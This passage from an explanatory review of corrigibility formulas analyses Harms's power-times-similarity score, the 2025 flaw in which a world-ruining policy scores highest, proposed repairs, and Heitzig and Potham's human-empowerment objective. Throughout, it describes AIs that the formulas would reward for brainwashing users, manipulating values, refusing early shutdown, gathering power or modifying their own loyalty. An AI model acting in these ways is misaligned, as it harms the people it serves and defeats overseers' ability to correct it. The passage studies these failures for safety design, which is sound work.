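| Train the servants and give Alice the drug | 26.8 | 0.6 | 16.1 |

Harms multiplied the power and similarity factors because he saw no sensible way to add them. A sum would require deciding how much power offsets a given change in values, whereas a product is high only if both factors are. He considered the similarity factor crude, since it also penalizes an AI for teaching someone philosophy.

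*Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal* summarizes the formula as empowerment times low impact. This slightly overstates what the formula covers, because the second factor measures only the impact on the principal's values. An AI could cut down every forest on Earth without lowering that factor, although people who might value forests would lose some power.

Harms listed other gaps in the score. It doesn't ensure that the AI will behave safely if its model of the world is wrong, gives the AI no specific reason to warn people of results they haven't foreseen, and provides no sensible guidance if the AI thinks its principal is dead. He also warned against making the formula central to training a very capable AI, because it would be impossible to calculate exactly at scale and he trusted people to spot bad behavior in concrete examples more than he trusted an approximation of an equation.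 Potham and Harms nevertheless include a formal score among several training methods to test. They would have agents maximize it in simulations with artificial principals, then use the successful runs as training data for language models.

### What happens at the button

Harms tested the score on the 2015 problem, in which the AI acts, the person may press a shutdown button, and the AI acts again. The AI's policy determines its first action and how it will respond to anything the person does.

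Suppose that half of the values in Q rate a running AI at 10 and a stopped one at 0, and the other half do the reverse. People with the second kind of values press the button unless something interferes. If the AI doesn't change anyone's values, the similarity is 1 under every policy. An AI that follows the null policy gives people no power over whether it runs, so each policy's corrigibility score is equal to the person's power:

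| What the AI does | Acting on own values | Acting on random values | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the button working and obeys it | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Disables the button and keeps running | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Shuts down before anyone can choose | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Frightens everyone into pressing the button, then obeys | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Reads people's wishes and ignores the button | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Only the first policy makes the result depend on what the person does. The AI has no reason to prevent a press or to force one, and designers don't have to find an exact payoff for shutdown, which a simple shutdown reward required. Unlike Holtman's agent, the AI isn't indifferent to the button. If the button were broken, the AI could raise its score from 0 to 5 by repairing it.

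Harms's AI waits for the press even if it is almost sure that the person wants it to stop. Half of the values in Q still favor keeping it on, and if it shut down early, it could no longer respond to someone who had those values. By contrast, the robot in *The Off-Switch Game* would switch itself off if it were confident the person wanted this.

Before the person chooses, the AI should therefore avoid changing their values, help them express those values, and make sure it can carry out whatever they ask. A button lets people express very little. In one of Potham and Harms's examples, an AI that doesn't speak English decides to learn it so that its principal can correct it in words. It studies only when it has resources to spare, and offers to try to forget the language if learning it turns out to be a mistake.

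Harms considered the extreme case in which a person's action reveals everything they value and the AI can arrange the domain however it likes. If the AI always does the best thing for the values it has been shown, the person's power is approximately

E[v(best outcome for v) − v(best outcome for v′)]

An AI gets closer to this limit by becoming more capable, including at satisfying requests nobody has made yet. Gathering resources in advance can therefore raise its score. Harms was more concerned about the subtraction. If the best outcome for cake lovers is worth 0 to pizza lovers, the AI could increase the difference by making that outcome worth −100 to them. He called this somewhat worrying and thought it needed more work.

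Harms expected the AI's response to depend only on the person's action, because he thought that also knowing the person's values would give the AI no advantage. In 2025 he found a disastrous policy that does gain from comparing the action with the values, and he abandoned the formula.

Even without that policy, the argument covers only part of the original problem. It has the principal act only once, so everything the AI does beforehand is preparation. In the 2015 version of the problem, the AI is supposed to be doing useful work when someone tells it to stop. To cover this, Harms had to let the principal give two instructions, first to make paperclips and later to shut down. With that change, it was less clear that the AI would obey the second instruction.

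## What the 2024 formula gets wrong about changing values and time

Harms published his formula with a warning that it was certainly wrong. He thought the most obvious fault was in the similarity factor, which lowers the score whenever people's values differ from what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. It does this whether the AI changed their values by brainwashing them or by teaching them something.

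### Lessons and propaganda

Suppose someone asks an AI to teach them philosophy. The AI already helps them in other ways, with an empowerment of 50 and a similarity of 0.9. The lessons would make the student better at working out and saying what they want, but would also change some of their views:

| What the AI does | Empowerment | Similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives no lessons | 50 | 0.9 | 45 |
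| Teaches philosophy | 60 | 0.6 | 36 |
| Teaches philosophy, then reverses the change in views | 60 | 0.9 | 54 |

If the AI can choose only between the first two policies, it refuses to teach. If the third is also available, the AI does something worse, because it gets the highest score by brainwashing the student back to their old opinions. Even if this erased the student's new skills, the score would return to 45, still above 36. Harms saw this danger himself. It extends beyond lessons, since working with an AI for years will change people in many ways.

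The baseline also includes whatever outsiders would have done to the principal. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Queen Alice prefers pizza to cake, and a cake company plans a campaign that would reduce this to 10%. If the AI trains her servants and lets the campaign go ahead, the similarity is 1 and the score is 19.2, as before. If it also blocks the campaign, the similarity falls to about 0.17 and the score to 3.3.

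One reader pointed out this problem and thought it would remain even if the principal asked for protection. Obeying such requests would increase Alice's empowerment, but her empowerment would have to exceed 111 to make up for the lost similarity, and the highest figure in the earlier examples was 26.8. Harms agreed and added that the AI couldn't even give people a general tool, such as a fortress, that they might use to keep manipulators out. In the extreme case, it might manipulate people on behalf of the outsiders. If training the servants happened to disrupt the cake company's campaign, the AI could raise its score from 3.3 back to 19.2 by running the campaign itself.

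The same reader had long doubted that corrigibility would spare designers from having to understand human values, and was disappointed because the earlier parts of Harms's work had sounded more optimistic. The reader asked how an AI could avoid manipulating values that nobody understands. Harms replied that designers still wouldn't have to supply an account of human values in advance, although the AI would have to develop a rough one to avoid disturbing those values. He agreed that the lack of progress on manipulation was disheartening. His distinction is real, but it doesn't fix the similarity factor, because even an AI that knew exactly what Alice valued would still need a way to distinguish education from brainwashing.

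### Two ways to permit some influence

One way to make that distinction is to go by what the principal wants now. A commenter suggested that a corrigible AI would do this, and that most people want others to leave their future values alone. Harms answered with an example. On Monday, he wants to be someone who will want to exercise on Tuesday, but he doesn't trust an AI to rearrange his neurons. He thought a corrigible AI should follow his instructions and ignore the wish, even if his distrust was unjustified, whereas an AI that served his wishes might rearrange his neurons anyway. The commenter replied that the AI should ask him what he meant if he had such mixed feelings. Harms pointed out that an AI can be sure what a person wants even when the person is confused, and then it might not ask.

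Another commenter proposed giving each instruction a budget of influence. The AI would compare the ordinary ways of carrying out "teach me philosophy" and choose one with a typical effect on the student's views. It would neither slant its explanations nor try to keep the student's views from changing. Harms thought something like this might work, but imagined a Propagandist who gives resources to any AI that brainwashes its principal into holding certain values. The AI could use its budget on a deal with the Propagandist and teach hardly any philosophy.

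The commenter answered that the kind of influence should also be typical of the task, and that the AI might do best to pass such offers on to the principal. For example, an insurance company might offer to pay someone to stop smoking, and that person might welcome both the money and the change. This seems better than a fixed penalty because it lets lessons change people, but somebody still has to decide what counts as typical, and if most AI tutors slanted their lessons, a slanted lesson would be within the budget.

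### Forcing an easy request

The similarity factor protects what people value, but an AI might also interfere with what they ask for. Harms replied that Alice has no power if she orders pizza whatever her tastes. This answers the case where the AI forces the same order on everyone, and the reader who had raised that case accepted the answer for a single choice. But it doesn't rule out deception that leaves people's orders dependent on their values. Suppose the kitchen has run out of broccoli, and the servants respond to an order for it by bringing pizza or cake at random. Someone who values broccoli at 90, pizza at 60 and cake at 0 can expect 30 from ordering broccoli and 60 from ordering pizza. The AI could get them to order pizza by telling them truthfully that the broccoli has run out, or falsely that the cook has poisoned it. People who like cake second best would order cake in either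 case, so orders would still depend on what people value. If the formula covers only dinner, the truth and the lie earn the same score.

Harms's reply also doesn't cover the case where an AI makes Alice love pizza. Her orders would follow her new tastes, so her power wouldn't fall, and only the similarity factor would count against the change.

The reader then asked about an AI that is busy with a task when someone tells it to shut down. The AI might prevent the shutdown instruction in order to do better on the task. Harms had tried to cover such cases by extending the formula across time, but found that the extension caused several new problems.

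### Averaging over time

The extended formula gives the principal separate values and a separate action at each time step. For any one step, it treats the principal's values and actions at all the other steps as part of the environment. The score is then an average over all T steps:

average corrigibility(π) = (1/T) × Σ empowermentₜ(π) × simₜ

Here simₜ is how similar the principal's values at step t would be under the AI's policy and under the null policy. A person on Monday and the same person on Tuesday therefore count as two principals with equal weight.

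Suppose the principal asks for paperclips on Monday and changes their mind on Tuesday. Sticking to Monday's order gives Monday's principal an empowerment of 40 and Tuesday's principal 0. Switching to the new order gives Monday's principal 0 and Tuesday's principal 30. If the similarity is 1 throughout, the AI scores 20 for sticking and 15 for switching, so it keeps making paperclips. Repeated orders to stop might eventually outweigh the first one, but they could never cancel it. Harms wasn't sure this was entirely bad, because an order to make the world good would also stay in force if a brain tumor made the principal wish for something terrible.

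The average can also give the AI a reason to refuse an early shutdown. Suppose it can give the principal 5 points of power at each of ten steps, and the principal asks it to shut down at the third:

| Response at step three | Steps with 5 points | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Shuts down | 3 | 1.5 |
| Refuses, then goes back to helping | 9 | 4.5 |

By shutting down, the AI would deprive the later principals of a powerful and obedient assistant. Similarly, it might refuse to spend resources because a later principal could want them. Evidence about what the real person will want doesn't change this, because the formula samples their future values from Q. Even if the AI were certain that the person would never want its help again, some of the sampled values would favor keeping it on.

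The third problem comes from the null policy. If an AI did nothing for years, its owners would probably switch it off and build another. If the replacement would gradually have changed their values, the similarity factor rewards the real AI for making the same changes, just as it rewarded the AI for running the cake company's campaign. The problem also reinforces itself, because an AI that expects its replacement to reason the same way has stronger grounds for thinking the replacement would have influenced people. Turner's non-obstruction had a similar weakness, since its baseline could depend on a series of replacement AIs.

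Harms thought that any one of these problems was a good reason to reject the average.

### Giving most weight to the present

Harms suggested that the AI should care mainly about the principal's power at the present moment. But a policy covers every situation the AI could meet, so it doesn't specify which moment is the present. Harms noted that a real machine has to infer the time from clocks and memories. If the AI can't observe any difference between Monday and Tuesday, it must behave the same way on both days. He therefore proposed replacing the equal weights with the AI's own probabilities for what time it is.

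On Tuesday, an AI might think there is a 98% chance that it is Tuesday and a 2% chance that it is still Monday. Sticking to Monday's order would score 0.02 × 40 = 0.8, and switching would score 0.98 × 30 = 29.4. The same weights largely remove the reason to refuse a shutdown, because the AI gives little weight to principals at later steps.

Harms also wanted a baseline in which the AI does nothing only for the present moment. In the discussion, he imagined an AI that tosses a quantum coin every minute and has a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of freezing for that minute. The baseline is then what the principal would value if the AI had just frozen. Nobody would build a replacement because of a one-minute pause, and a cake company couldn't do much in that time. The AI could therefore build a fortress on request, even if it greatly affected the principal's values over several years.

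But a baseline that allows slow changes caused by a fortress may also allow slow manipulation. An AI could lower the chance that Alice prefers pizza from 90% to 50% in 400 steps of a tenth of a percentage point, and the similarity would stay above 0.99999 at every step. If the change made her better at ordering, as the drug did in the earlier example, the AI would gain from it and lose almost nothing. Harms suggested adding a penalty for manipulating past and future principals, spread over a longer period, which might catch this. He didn't work out how large the penalty should be, and one that covered enough time to catch slow manipulation might bring back the objection to the fortress.

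### An AI that preserves today's loyalty

One reader worried that an AI that cared only about serving its principal as they are at the present step would modify itself. On November 6, it wants to serve the principal of November 6, but on November 7 it will want to serve the principal of that day. It could prevent this change by rewriting itself to serve the November 6 principal forever. The reader also considered an AI that cared about nothing after the present step, but it might be bad at long-term planning.

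Harms replied that a corrigible agent wouldn't behave this way. If the principal didn't know that the AI's loyalty would shift the next day, the AI would tell them and ask whether they wanted to fix it. If they did know, it would leave things as they were. But this describes the AI Harms wants, which may differ from the one that scores highest under his formula. He had already noted that the formula has no specific term for warning people about things they haven't foreseen.

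Harms's second answer was about the formula itself. If only one step counts, everything afterward is part of the domain, the part of the world whose outcome matters. The AI will therefore modify itself if the principal's action indicates that they want their present self to have priority over their future selves, and it won't if the action indicates that they want to stay in control. But the order "make paperclips" doesn't indicate which they want. According to Harms, that depends on who else, among the people with sampled values, would give the same order. He agreed that there would be a problem if nearly all of them valued only paperclips.

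Suppose people who value only paperclips get 100 if the AI locks in their order and 90 if it stays open to new ones, while everyone else who gives the order gets 0 and 100. Counting only how well the AI serves the people who give the order, the results are:

| Share who value only paperclips | AI locks in the order | AI stays open to new orders |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 95 |
| 95% | 95 | 90.5 |

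The second row may be more realistic, because Q gives extra weight to simple values, and "as many paperclips as possible" is a simpler value than "some paperclips, unless I change my mind." Harms chose this weighting to avoid rewarding random values, but it could make the case he was worried about more common.

The reader accepted his answer but still doubted that anyone could train a competitive AI to have only short-term goals.

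### The warning about training

In *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications* (2026), Harms still considers formulas extremely valuable for testing intuitions, though he gives them a limited role in AI development. His research fund has awarded $20,000 to Xuanyi Wang and Shuo Li Liu for an eight-week attempt at a new formula, according to *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1* (2026). They plan to base it on things researchers can observe, such as records of people correcting an AI. Harms wasn't sure they would make progress.

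Harms wrote in 2024 that it would be "a grave mistake" to center the training of any very capable AI on his attempts at a formula. He thought developers would do better to have the AI imitate carefully chosen examples of corrigible behavior, from which it might learn the general idea.

The reader who had felt let down by the similarity factor asked where the examples of not manipulating people would come from. If each example reflected a different idea of manipulation, the AI would learn a sensible rule only by luck. Harms accepted that the first examples would be a mixture, but wanted them to be conservative and uncontroversial. Developers would choose a small set of familiar tasks, try to identify every form manipulation could take in them, and train the AI to be passive everywhere else. They would then relax the restrictions gradually as they ran experiments. He expected an early system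 to learn many wrong lessons, but hoped it would err on the side of caution.

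## The policy that obeys only when choice and values disagree (Harms, 2025)

The faults Harms listed in 2024 were in the similarity factor and the extension to many time steps. In late 2025 he found a worse one in the measure of one person's power at one moment, which had seemed sound. An AI could get the highest possible score by obeying people only when they ask for something they don't want, and making the world as bad as it can when they ask for something they do want.

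### How the AI can tell the two terms apart

The formula samples two sets of values, v and v′, and compares two outcomes in which Alice's real values are v′. In the first she acts on v, as if by mistake, and in the second she acts on v′. The formula rates both outcomes by v.

Harms simplified this by assuming that an action reveals exactly which values the person is acting on, and that the AI can bring about any outcome. The AI's behavior is then a function f with two inputs, the person's real values and the values shown by their action. For example, f(cake, pizza) is what the AI does for a cake lover who orders pizza. The formula becomes

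power = E[v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′))]

In 2024, Harms had reasoned that the AI would maximize this by obeying. In the first term, the AI learns what to aim for from the order. In the second, it sees only v′, so it doesn't know which values will be used to rate the outcome and can't deliberately make the outcome bad by those values. If it stopped following orders in the second term, it would risk also doing so in the first and lowering its score.

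The last step is wrong, because the AI can tell the terms apart by comparing its two inputs. In the second term they always match, but in the first they match only if v and v′ are the same. The AI doesn't know v, but some outcomes are terrible by almost any values, so it can follow the order when the inputs differ and ruin everything when they match. If v and v′ are the same, the two terms cancel out, so the ruin never counts against it.

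Real people mostly act on their own values. Alice orders her favorite food 90% of the time, so she would usually trigger the ruin.

### An example with three foods

Harms gave the argument in algebra, but his formula is easy to apply to a small numerical example. Suppose Alice's favorite food is equally likely to be pizza, cake or broccoli. She values her favorite at 1, the other two foods at 0, and a ruined kitchen with nothing to eat at −1.

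| Sampled values v and v′ | Chance | AI that always obeys | AI that ruins matching orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 1/3 | 1 − 1 = 0 | −1 − (−1) = 0 |
| Different | 2/3 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| Average | | 2/3 | 4/3 |

The ruinous policy scores twice as high as obedience. No policy can score higher, because no two outcomes on this scale differ by more than 2. With 100 possible favorites instead of three, obedience would score 0.99 and the ruinous policy 1.98.

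The similarity factor doesn't help either, because the AI can leave Alice's values alone and wait for her order.

A more powerful AI could cause much worse harm than a missed dinner. It gains by choosing whatever is worst according to the widest range of sampled values, with simple values counting most. Harms expected it to make itself impossible to correct and then turn as much of the universe as it could into garbage. He thought it might also torture people and try to do the same to aliens.

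The policy works only if the AI can learn Alice's real values from something other than her order, such as her face or her diary. But its knowledge doesn't have to be very accurate. Suppose it guesses her real favorite correctly with probability q and, when wrong, is equally likely to guess either of the other two foods. If it ruins the kitchen whenever her order matches its guess, it scores 4q/3, which is more than it would score by obeying when q is above one half. At 60% accuracy it scores 0.8, compared with 0.67 for obeying.

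The formula uses v′ as Alice's real values in both terms so that servants who read her face get no credit, and this safeguard creates the loophole. If the first term instead took the values she acts on as her real values, the ruinous policy would score −1 − (−1) = 0, but servants who read her face would score 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, the same as servants who obey her.

### Dropping the subtraction

Harms considered two repairs. The more obvious is to remove the second term and maximize

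power′ = E[v(f(v′, v))]

In the example, obedience now scores 1 and the ruinous policy scores 1/3, because the ruinous policy loses points whenever v and v′ are the same and no second term now cancels the loss. The margin shrinks as the number of possible values grows. With 100 favorites, the scores are 1 and 0.98. An exact maximizer would still obey, but an approximate one might not distinguish the two policies. Orders that match people's real values make up most of what the AI would face in use, but only 1% of the cases the formula counts.

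Harms was more worried about vague requests. Suppose people with ten different sets of values would all say "get everything ready." Eight of them rate the AI first taking control of some factories at 1, and the other two rate it at −1. Everyone rates waiting at 0. The AI scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for taking the factories and 0 for waiting. Under the original formula, both would score 0, because an order that everyone would give provides no evidence about anyone's values.

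The AI would still have a reason to give people a clearer way of saying what they want, since it could then satisfy all ten. But Harms thought it might gather power in the meantime on behalf of the most typical values.

One reader suggested replacing Q with a learned estimate of the fairly short-term goals people might have, and thought this would fix the formula. It would probably lead the AI to guess at more modest goals, since few people who ask for something to be ready want control of the factories. But the AI would still be acting on a guess, and Harms had objected to an AI that relies on its own idea of what people want.

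Harms had included the subtraction to set a sensible zero point. Suppose servants who try to follow Alice's orders get them right 70% of the time, for a score of 0.7. Others ignore her and serve a stew that she would rate at 0.8 whatever her favorite food was. Ignoring her would score higher without the subtraction, which reduces the stew's score to 0 because her order makes no difference to what she eats.

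### Adding a third set of values

The other repair keeps the subtraction but makes the two terms harder to tell apart. It adds a third set of sampled values, v*, as the person's real values in the second term:

power* = E[v(f(v′, v))] − E[v(f(v*, v′))]

The order now matches the real values one time in three in both terms, so the ruinous policy does damage in the first term as often as in the second. The policy's score is 1/3 − (−1/9) = 4/9, which is lower than obedience's score of 2/3.

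Harms believed that this would stop the AI from getting anything useful out of the person's real values, and the simplified formula supports this. Both terms average over the real values in the same way, so the best response to an order is the same whether the person really loves pizza or cake.

Harms didn't think designers could get the same result by having the AI assume that it can't see what people value. If the assumption were false, nobody could predict how the resulting policy would behave in the real world. Designers would instead have to teach the AI to ignore people's values even when it could see them.

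But the AI can still raise its score by making the outcome worse according to values it wasn't asked to serve. Suppose that when Alice orders pizza, the AI brings her a slightly worse pizza, worth 0.9, and ensures that she would have rated the result −1 if she had preferred cake or broccoli. It treats the other two orders the same way. The first term of its score is then 0.9, and the second is (0.9 − 1 − 1)/3, or about −0.37. Subtracting the second term from the first gives a score of about 1.27.

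| Formula | Always obeys | Ruins matching orders | Obeys but harms other values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms's 2024 formula | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.27 |
| Without the subtraction | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| With a third set of values | 0.67 | 0.44 | 1.27 |

All these scores come from applying the formulas to the three-food example. In the last row, the trade raises the AI's score even if Alice loses nearly everything. An AI that brought her a pizza worth only 0.1 would score 0.73, still more than it would get by obeying.

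Harms was already worried about this danger from the subtraction in 2024, and his second repair does not remove it. Alice would suffer if she later changed her mind, and so would anyone else at court who really did prefer cake.

Harms didn't defend either repair for long. He thought the second made the formula more complicated, kept the minus sign, and didn't capture what it means to have power.

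### A reader's repair

A later reader was more hopeful and suggested limiting how much the AI could gain from the subtracted term. The reader's formula takes the value of people acting on their own values and subtracts either the value of their acting on other values or the value of taking no action, whichever is larger. If Harms's formula used the same limit, the AI would gain nothing more by making the outcome under other values worse than inaction.

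The reader gave the idea in a single line, which leaves two things open. One is whether to pick the larger quantity separately for each pair of sampled values or only after averaging. The other is whose inaction counts. In the three-food example, these choices change the answer:

| Version of the repair | Always obeys | Ruins matching orders | Obeys but harms other values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pair compared separately, inaction worth 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
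| Averages compared, inaction worth 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| Either method, inaction worth −1 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.27 |

The first version works for these numbers. The second prevents the ruin but still rewards the AI for harming other values, because a loss to cake lovers can offset a gain to people who share Alice's tastes. The third leaves both bad policies as attractive as under the original formula.

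Inaction might be worth −1 under either of two readings. If it means that the person does nothing, the AI decides what happens next and can arrange for the person's inaction to lead to ruin. If it means that the AI does nothing, the AI can't manipulate that value, but the protection disappears when things were going to end in ruin anyway. Turner's non-obstruction had the same gap.

Even the first version leaves the AI a smaller incentive to make outcomes worse. Suppose bringing Alice her pizza would also be worth 0.5 to someone with other tastes. The AI then scores 0.33, but it scores 0.6 if it gives her a pizza worth 0.9 and makes sure that this would be worth nothing to anyone with other tastes.

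The reader also mentioned a simpler version that subtracts only half of the second term, and expected it to prevent the ruin but not to stop the AI from gathering resources to give to the user. Subtracting half isn't enough in Harms's simplified formula. With three foods, obedience and the ruinous policy tie at 0.83, and with ten, obedience scores 0.95 and the ruinous policy scores 1.3. The half-sized term works better if the person's real values in the first term are the ones they act on, but then the AI again gets credit for reading faces.

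The reader wanted someone to test such repairs intensively, but didn't know who would do it.

### How the flaw went unnoticed

The formula had been public for more than a year when Harms came across the flaw, which appears even with a single time step. He was working through a toy problem for a reader who had been asking him how the formula handled shutdown. The reader had already decided that the single-step case looked fine and had moved on to the harder case with several steps.

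None of the other researchers who read the work had pointed out the flaw either. Harms admitted that not many had checked his mathematics and that, as far as he knew, nobody else at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had examined it seriously. One commenter thought he should turn the episode into an exercise by presenting the formula and the reasons for hope, then telling readers it was dangerously broken and asking them to work out why. Researchers rarely get to practice attacking an ambitious theory, and the commenter wanted more people to publish their broken ideas this way.

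In the meantime, Potham and Harms had included such a score in their training plan, and suggested that what simulated agents learned about it could supply extra rewards for language models. The software could read simulated principals' values directly, so an agent with access to those values could carry out the ruinous policy perfectly. Its runs would count as successful even though it wrecked the world whenever its principal sincerely asked for something. The plan also included examples of good behavior, human feedback and adversarial tests, any of which might have caught this.

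Harms added warnings to his original work and apologized to anyone he had misled. He decided to abandon the formula and keep it only as a cautionary tale. He thought the most important lesson was not to trust his math, since he had missed a fairly obvious problem. He also took the mistake as very weak evidence that a sign error could one day cause suffering on an enormous scale.

His more specific advice was to be extremely careful about putting a minus sign in front of anything that stands for human values, even hypothetical ones. An AI that maximizes a difference can gain by raising the first quantity or lowering the second, and if the second is somebody's welfare, lowering it hurts them. Holtman's factory agent exploited a minus sign in much the same way through virtual self-sabotage, but it reduced only a forecast of its own rewards. Subtraction is dangerous when the AI controls the quantity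 being subtracted. Harms's formula also subtracts the power people would have under the null policy, but the AI can't change that by behaving differently.

### The case for corrigibility without the formula

Harms gave up the formula but still thought that corrigibility was a better target for AI training than human values. An AI that was nearly corrigible might help people correct its remaining flaws, while one with nearly the right values could be catastrophic. He also considered corrigibility much simpler than human values, so developers would have less to get right when conveying it to the AI. He still wanted corrigibility to be the AI's only goal, since an AI with any other goal might resist correction for the sake of that goal.

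None of these arguments depends on the formula. The first, however, depends on developers being able to notice and fix an AI's remaining flaws, and Harms became less confident about that at the same time. He had described corrigibility as an attractor basin, a region where an imperfect AI tends to move toward the ideal. Jeremy Gillen, a former researcher at the same institute, persuaded him that this picture was misleading, because two AIs can behave almost equally well and still be built very differently. If no neural network could be perfectly corrigible, for example, developers might get close and then have to start again with another kind of system.

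In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, Shapira moderated a discussion between Gillen and Harms. Gillen agreed that corrigibility was a very good target, but he didn't think developers could reach it by finding and patching failures one at a time. He would first want a much deeper understanding of how AI systems work. Harms said corrigibility was probably "the least stupid thing" to aim for in training a powerful AI. He thought it might leave developers with five problems to solve instead of six, but he still opposed building a superintelligence, even a corrigible one, because he expected the attempt to fail.

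By the time he gave up the formula, Harms had accepted much of Gillen's objection. He compared the problem to an engine that makes a grinding noise. A mechanic can tinker until the noise stops, but needs to drive the car or understand engines to know whether the fault is gone. Developers can't safely test a very powerful AI by releasing it, so they need a theory of how it thinks. Without one, Harms expected them to stop finding flaws long before they had fixed them all.

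One reader replied that developers might need only small changes, but would have to take care to land back in the basin after a large one. Gillen asked how developers would know whether they were in the basin. The reader suggested training overseers to reward corrigible behavior accurately and monitoring the AI's reasoning, but conceded that the basin might not be real. The reader didn't expect corrigibility to work for the most powerful systems, but valued it as a safer way to get useful work out of AI before those systems arrive.

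In *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026), Harms makes the case more optimistically, writing that imperfectly corrigible AIs may still help people find the AIs' flaws, which gives some hope for "something closer to an iterative approach." He acknowledges that people could misuse an obedient AI, but thinks society has more experience with that problem and can use familiar remedies such as democratic oversight. The fund planned to award at least $200,000 that year for theory and experiments.

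Harms still wanted new formulas. According to *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications*, he received more than 100 applications in the first round, but almost nobody proposed to formalize corrigibility mathematically. He funded an attempt by Wang and Liu. According to *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1*, they will try to prove that their definition leads to behavior such as accepting shutdown and following instructions safely, then check the proofs with the proof checker Lean. Harms's own work lacked this step. Lean can't verify that a definition means what its author intended, but an attempt to prove that the highest-scoring policy under Harms's formula obeys its principal would have failed, because in the three-food example that policy ruins the kitchen.

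## Adding up human power over goals, people and time (Heitzig and Potham, 2025–2026)

Harms's formula failed because the AI could gain by lowering a quantity that the formula subtracted. Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Ram Potham, who had worked with Harms on his training plan, proposed an objective that adds quantities instead of subtracting them. The objective, introduced in July 2025 in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, counts how many different goals each person could reach, then combines the counts over everyone affected and over time. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, August 2026) derives most of a revised version from axioms.

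The objective has no separate term for corrigibility. Heitzig and Potham hope that pursuing human power in general will lead an AI to accept correction.

### One person's power

A goal here is a set of states of the world, such as all those in which the walls are blue. The AI doesn't know anyone's actual goals and doesn't try to guess them. For each goal g that a person might have, it estimates how well they could reach it from the current state s:

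C(s, g) = 1 if s satisfies g, and otherwise γ_h × E[C(s′, g)]

Here s′ is the next state, and γ_h is a discount slightly below 1, so early success counts for more. C is 0 if the process ends before the person reaches g. The average E depends on the AI's policy and on a model of how someone with goal g would behave. C is therefore like attainable utility, but it runs from 0 to 1 and allows for the person making mistakes.

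Because the formula accounts for people's mistakes, the AI avoids overwhelming them with options. If someone is about 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular other one, the AI would offer them about 19 options, because with more they would pick wrongly too often. An AI maximizing the older measure of empowerment, which ignores such mistakes, would offer as many as it could.

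A person's power, in bits, is

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

where the sum covers all their possible goals. Someone who can reliably reach any of eight goals has 3 bits. Heitzig and Potham set ζ above 1, usually at 2, so that the AI prefers to give people reliable control. A choice between two certain outcomes is worth log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, is worth log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits. With ζ at 1, the two would tie.

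### Everyone's power, over time

The next formula combines the power of all the people affected:

P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ I(s))

With ξ at 1, each person adds a penalty of 1 divided by the number of goals they can effectively reach. Someone with two goals adds 0.5 and someone with ten adds 0.1, so the AI gains little by giving more power to people who already have a lot. Suppose two people can each reach two goals, for a total penalty of 1. If the AI leaves one of them with only one goal, that person alone adds 1, so the total will be above 1 however many goals the other can reach.

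This protection weakens as the group grows. Three people with two goals each have a total penalty of 1.5. If the AI left one person with a single goal and gave the others eight each, the total would fall to 1 + 0.125 + 0.125 = 1.25, so the AI would make the trade. Heitzig and Potham prove that one person's last choice is safe against any gains to 2^ξ − 1 others who start in the same position. Protecting it against gains to eight billion others would require a ξ of about 33, and the AI would then care about almost nobody except the person with the least power.

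The last step covers the future:

L(s) = −log₂ E[(Σ γ_r^t × 2^(−η P(s_t)))^ρ]

The sum runs over future steps t, with a discount γ_r, and E averages over possible futures. A higher η makes the AI less willing to sacrifice people's power at one time for more at another, and a higher ρ makes it less willing to gamble with that power. Suppose ξ, η and ρ are all 1 and we ignore the discount. Someone who can reach four goals at each of two steps has a total penalty of 0.5. Someone who can reach one goal now and 16 later has a penalty of 1.06, although the bits add up to four in both cases. Being certain to have four reachable goals gives a penalty of 0.25, while an even chance of having one or 16 gives 0.53.

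The 2025 version had no ρ, which is equivalent to setting ρ to 1, and it justified its formulas mostly as convenient choices. The later version derives more of them from axioms. For example, the logarithm in I follows from several axioms, including one that a person's power in two unrelated situations should add up. But the axioms about time and risk also permit an AI that is neutral about unevenness, or even prefers it. Heitzig and Potham rule this out by choosing positive values for η and ρ, which they call normative parameters.

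### Soft maximization

The AI doesn't always take the action with the best score. It chooses action a with a probability proportional to

(E[2^(−L(s′))])^(−β_r)

The quantity in the outer brackets is the expected penalty after the action. With β_r at 5, an action with half the penalty of another is 2⁵ = 32 times as likely to be chosen. Heitzig and Potham call this soft maximization. They expect their measure to miss some important aspects of power, which a strict maximizer might drive to terrible values.

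Softness reduces this danger but doesn't remove it, since the AI would be 32 times as likely to choose a loophole that appeared to halve the penalty as to choose the honest alternative. Softness also makes the AI act at random some of the time. In one example from the 2025 version, an AI has a switch that destroys the world, and there is always some chance that the AI will flip it.

In a small world that never returns to an earlier state, a computer can work out the policy by backward induction. It starts with the final states, where C is either 0 or 1, then moves back one step at a time. At each state it calculates how people would behave for each goal, how the AI would act, and how much power this gives everyone.

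For larger worlds, Heitzig and Potham proposed learning in two phases. The system first learns how people with each possible goal would behave, then holds that model fixed while it learns the AI's policy. They expected the first phase to converge reliably but were less sure about the second, because the AI's policy and people's power depend on each other.

Heitzig and Potham tried the method in a small grid where a locked door stood between a person and the square they wanted. In all five training runs, the AI fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without knowing which square the person wanted. The objective can evidently produce useful help, but the grid had only one person and no off-switch, so the experiment didn't test correction. The 2026 version leaves experiments to a companion paper.

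### Asking for confirmation

A small case in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* shows how the objective can lead to cautious obedience. A person wants the AI to do either A or B, but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The AI commits to acting once it has k matching answers in a row (an order and k − 1 confirmations). With k = 2, both answers are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1%. In the other 18% of cases they disagree, and the person starts again.

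If p is the chance that all k answers are right and q the chance that they disagree, then

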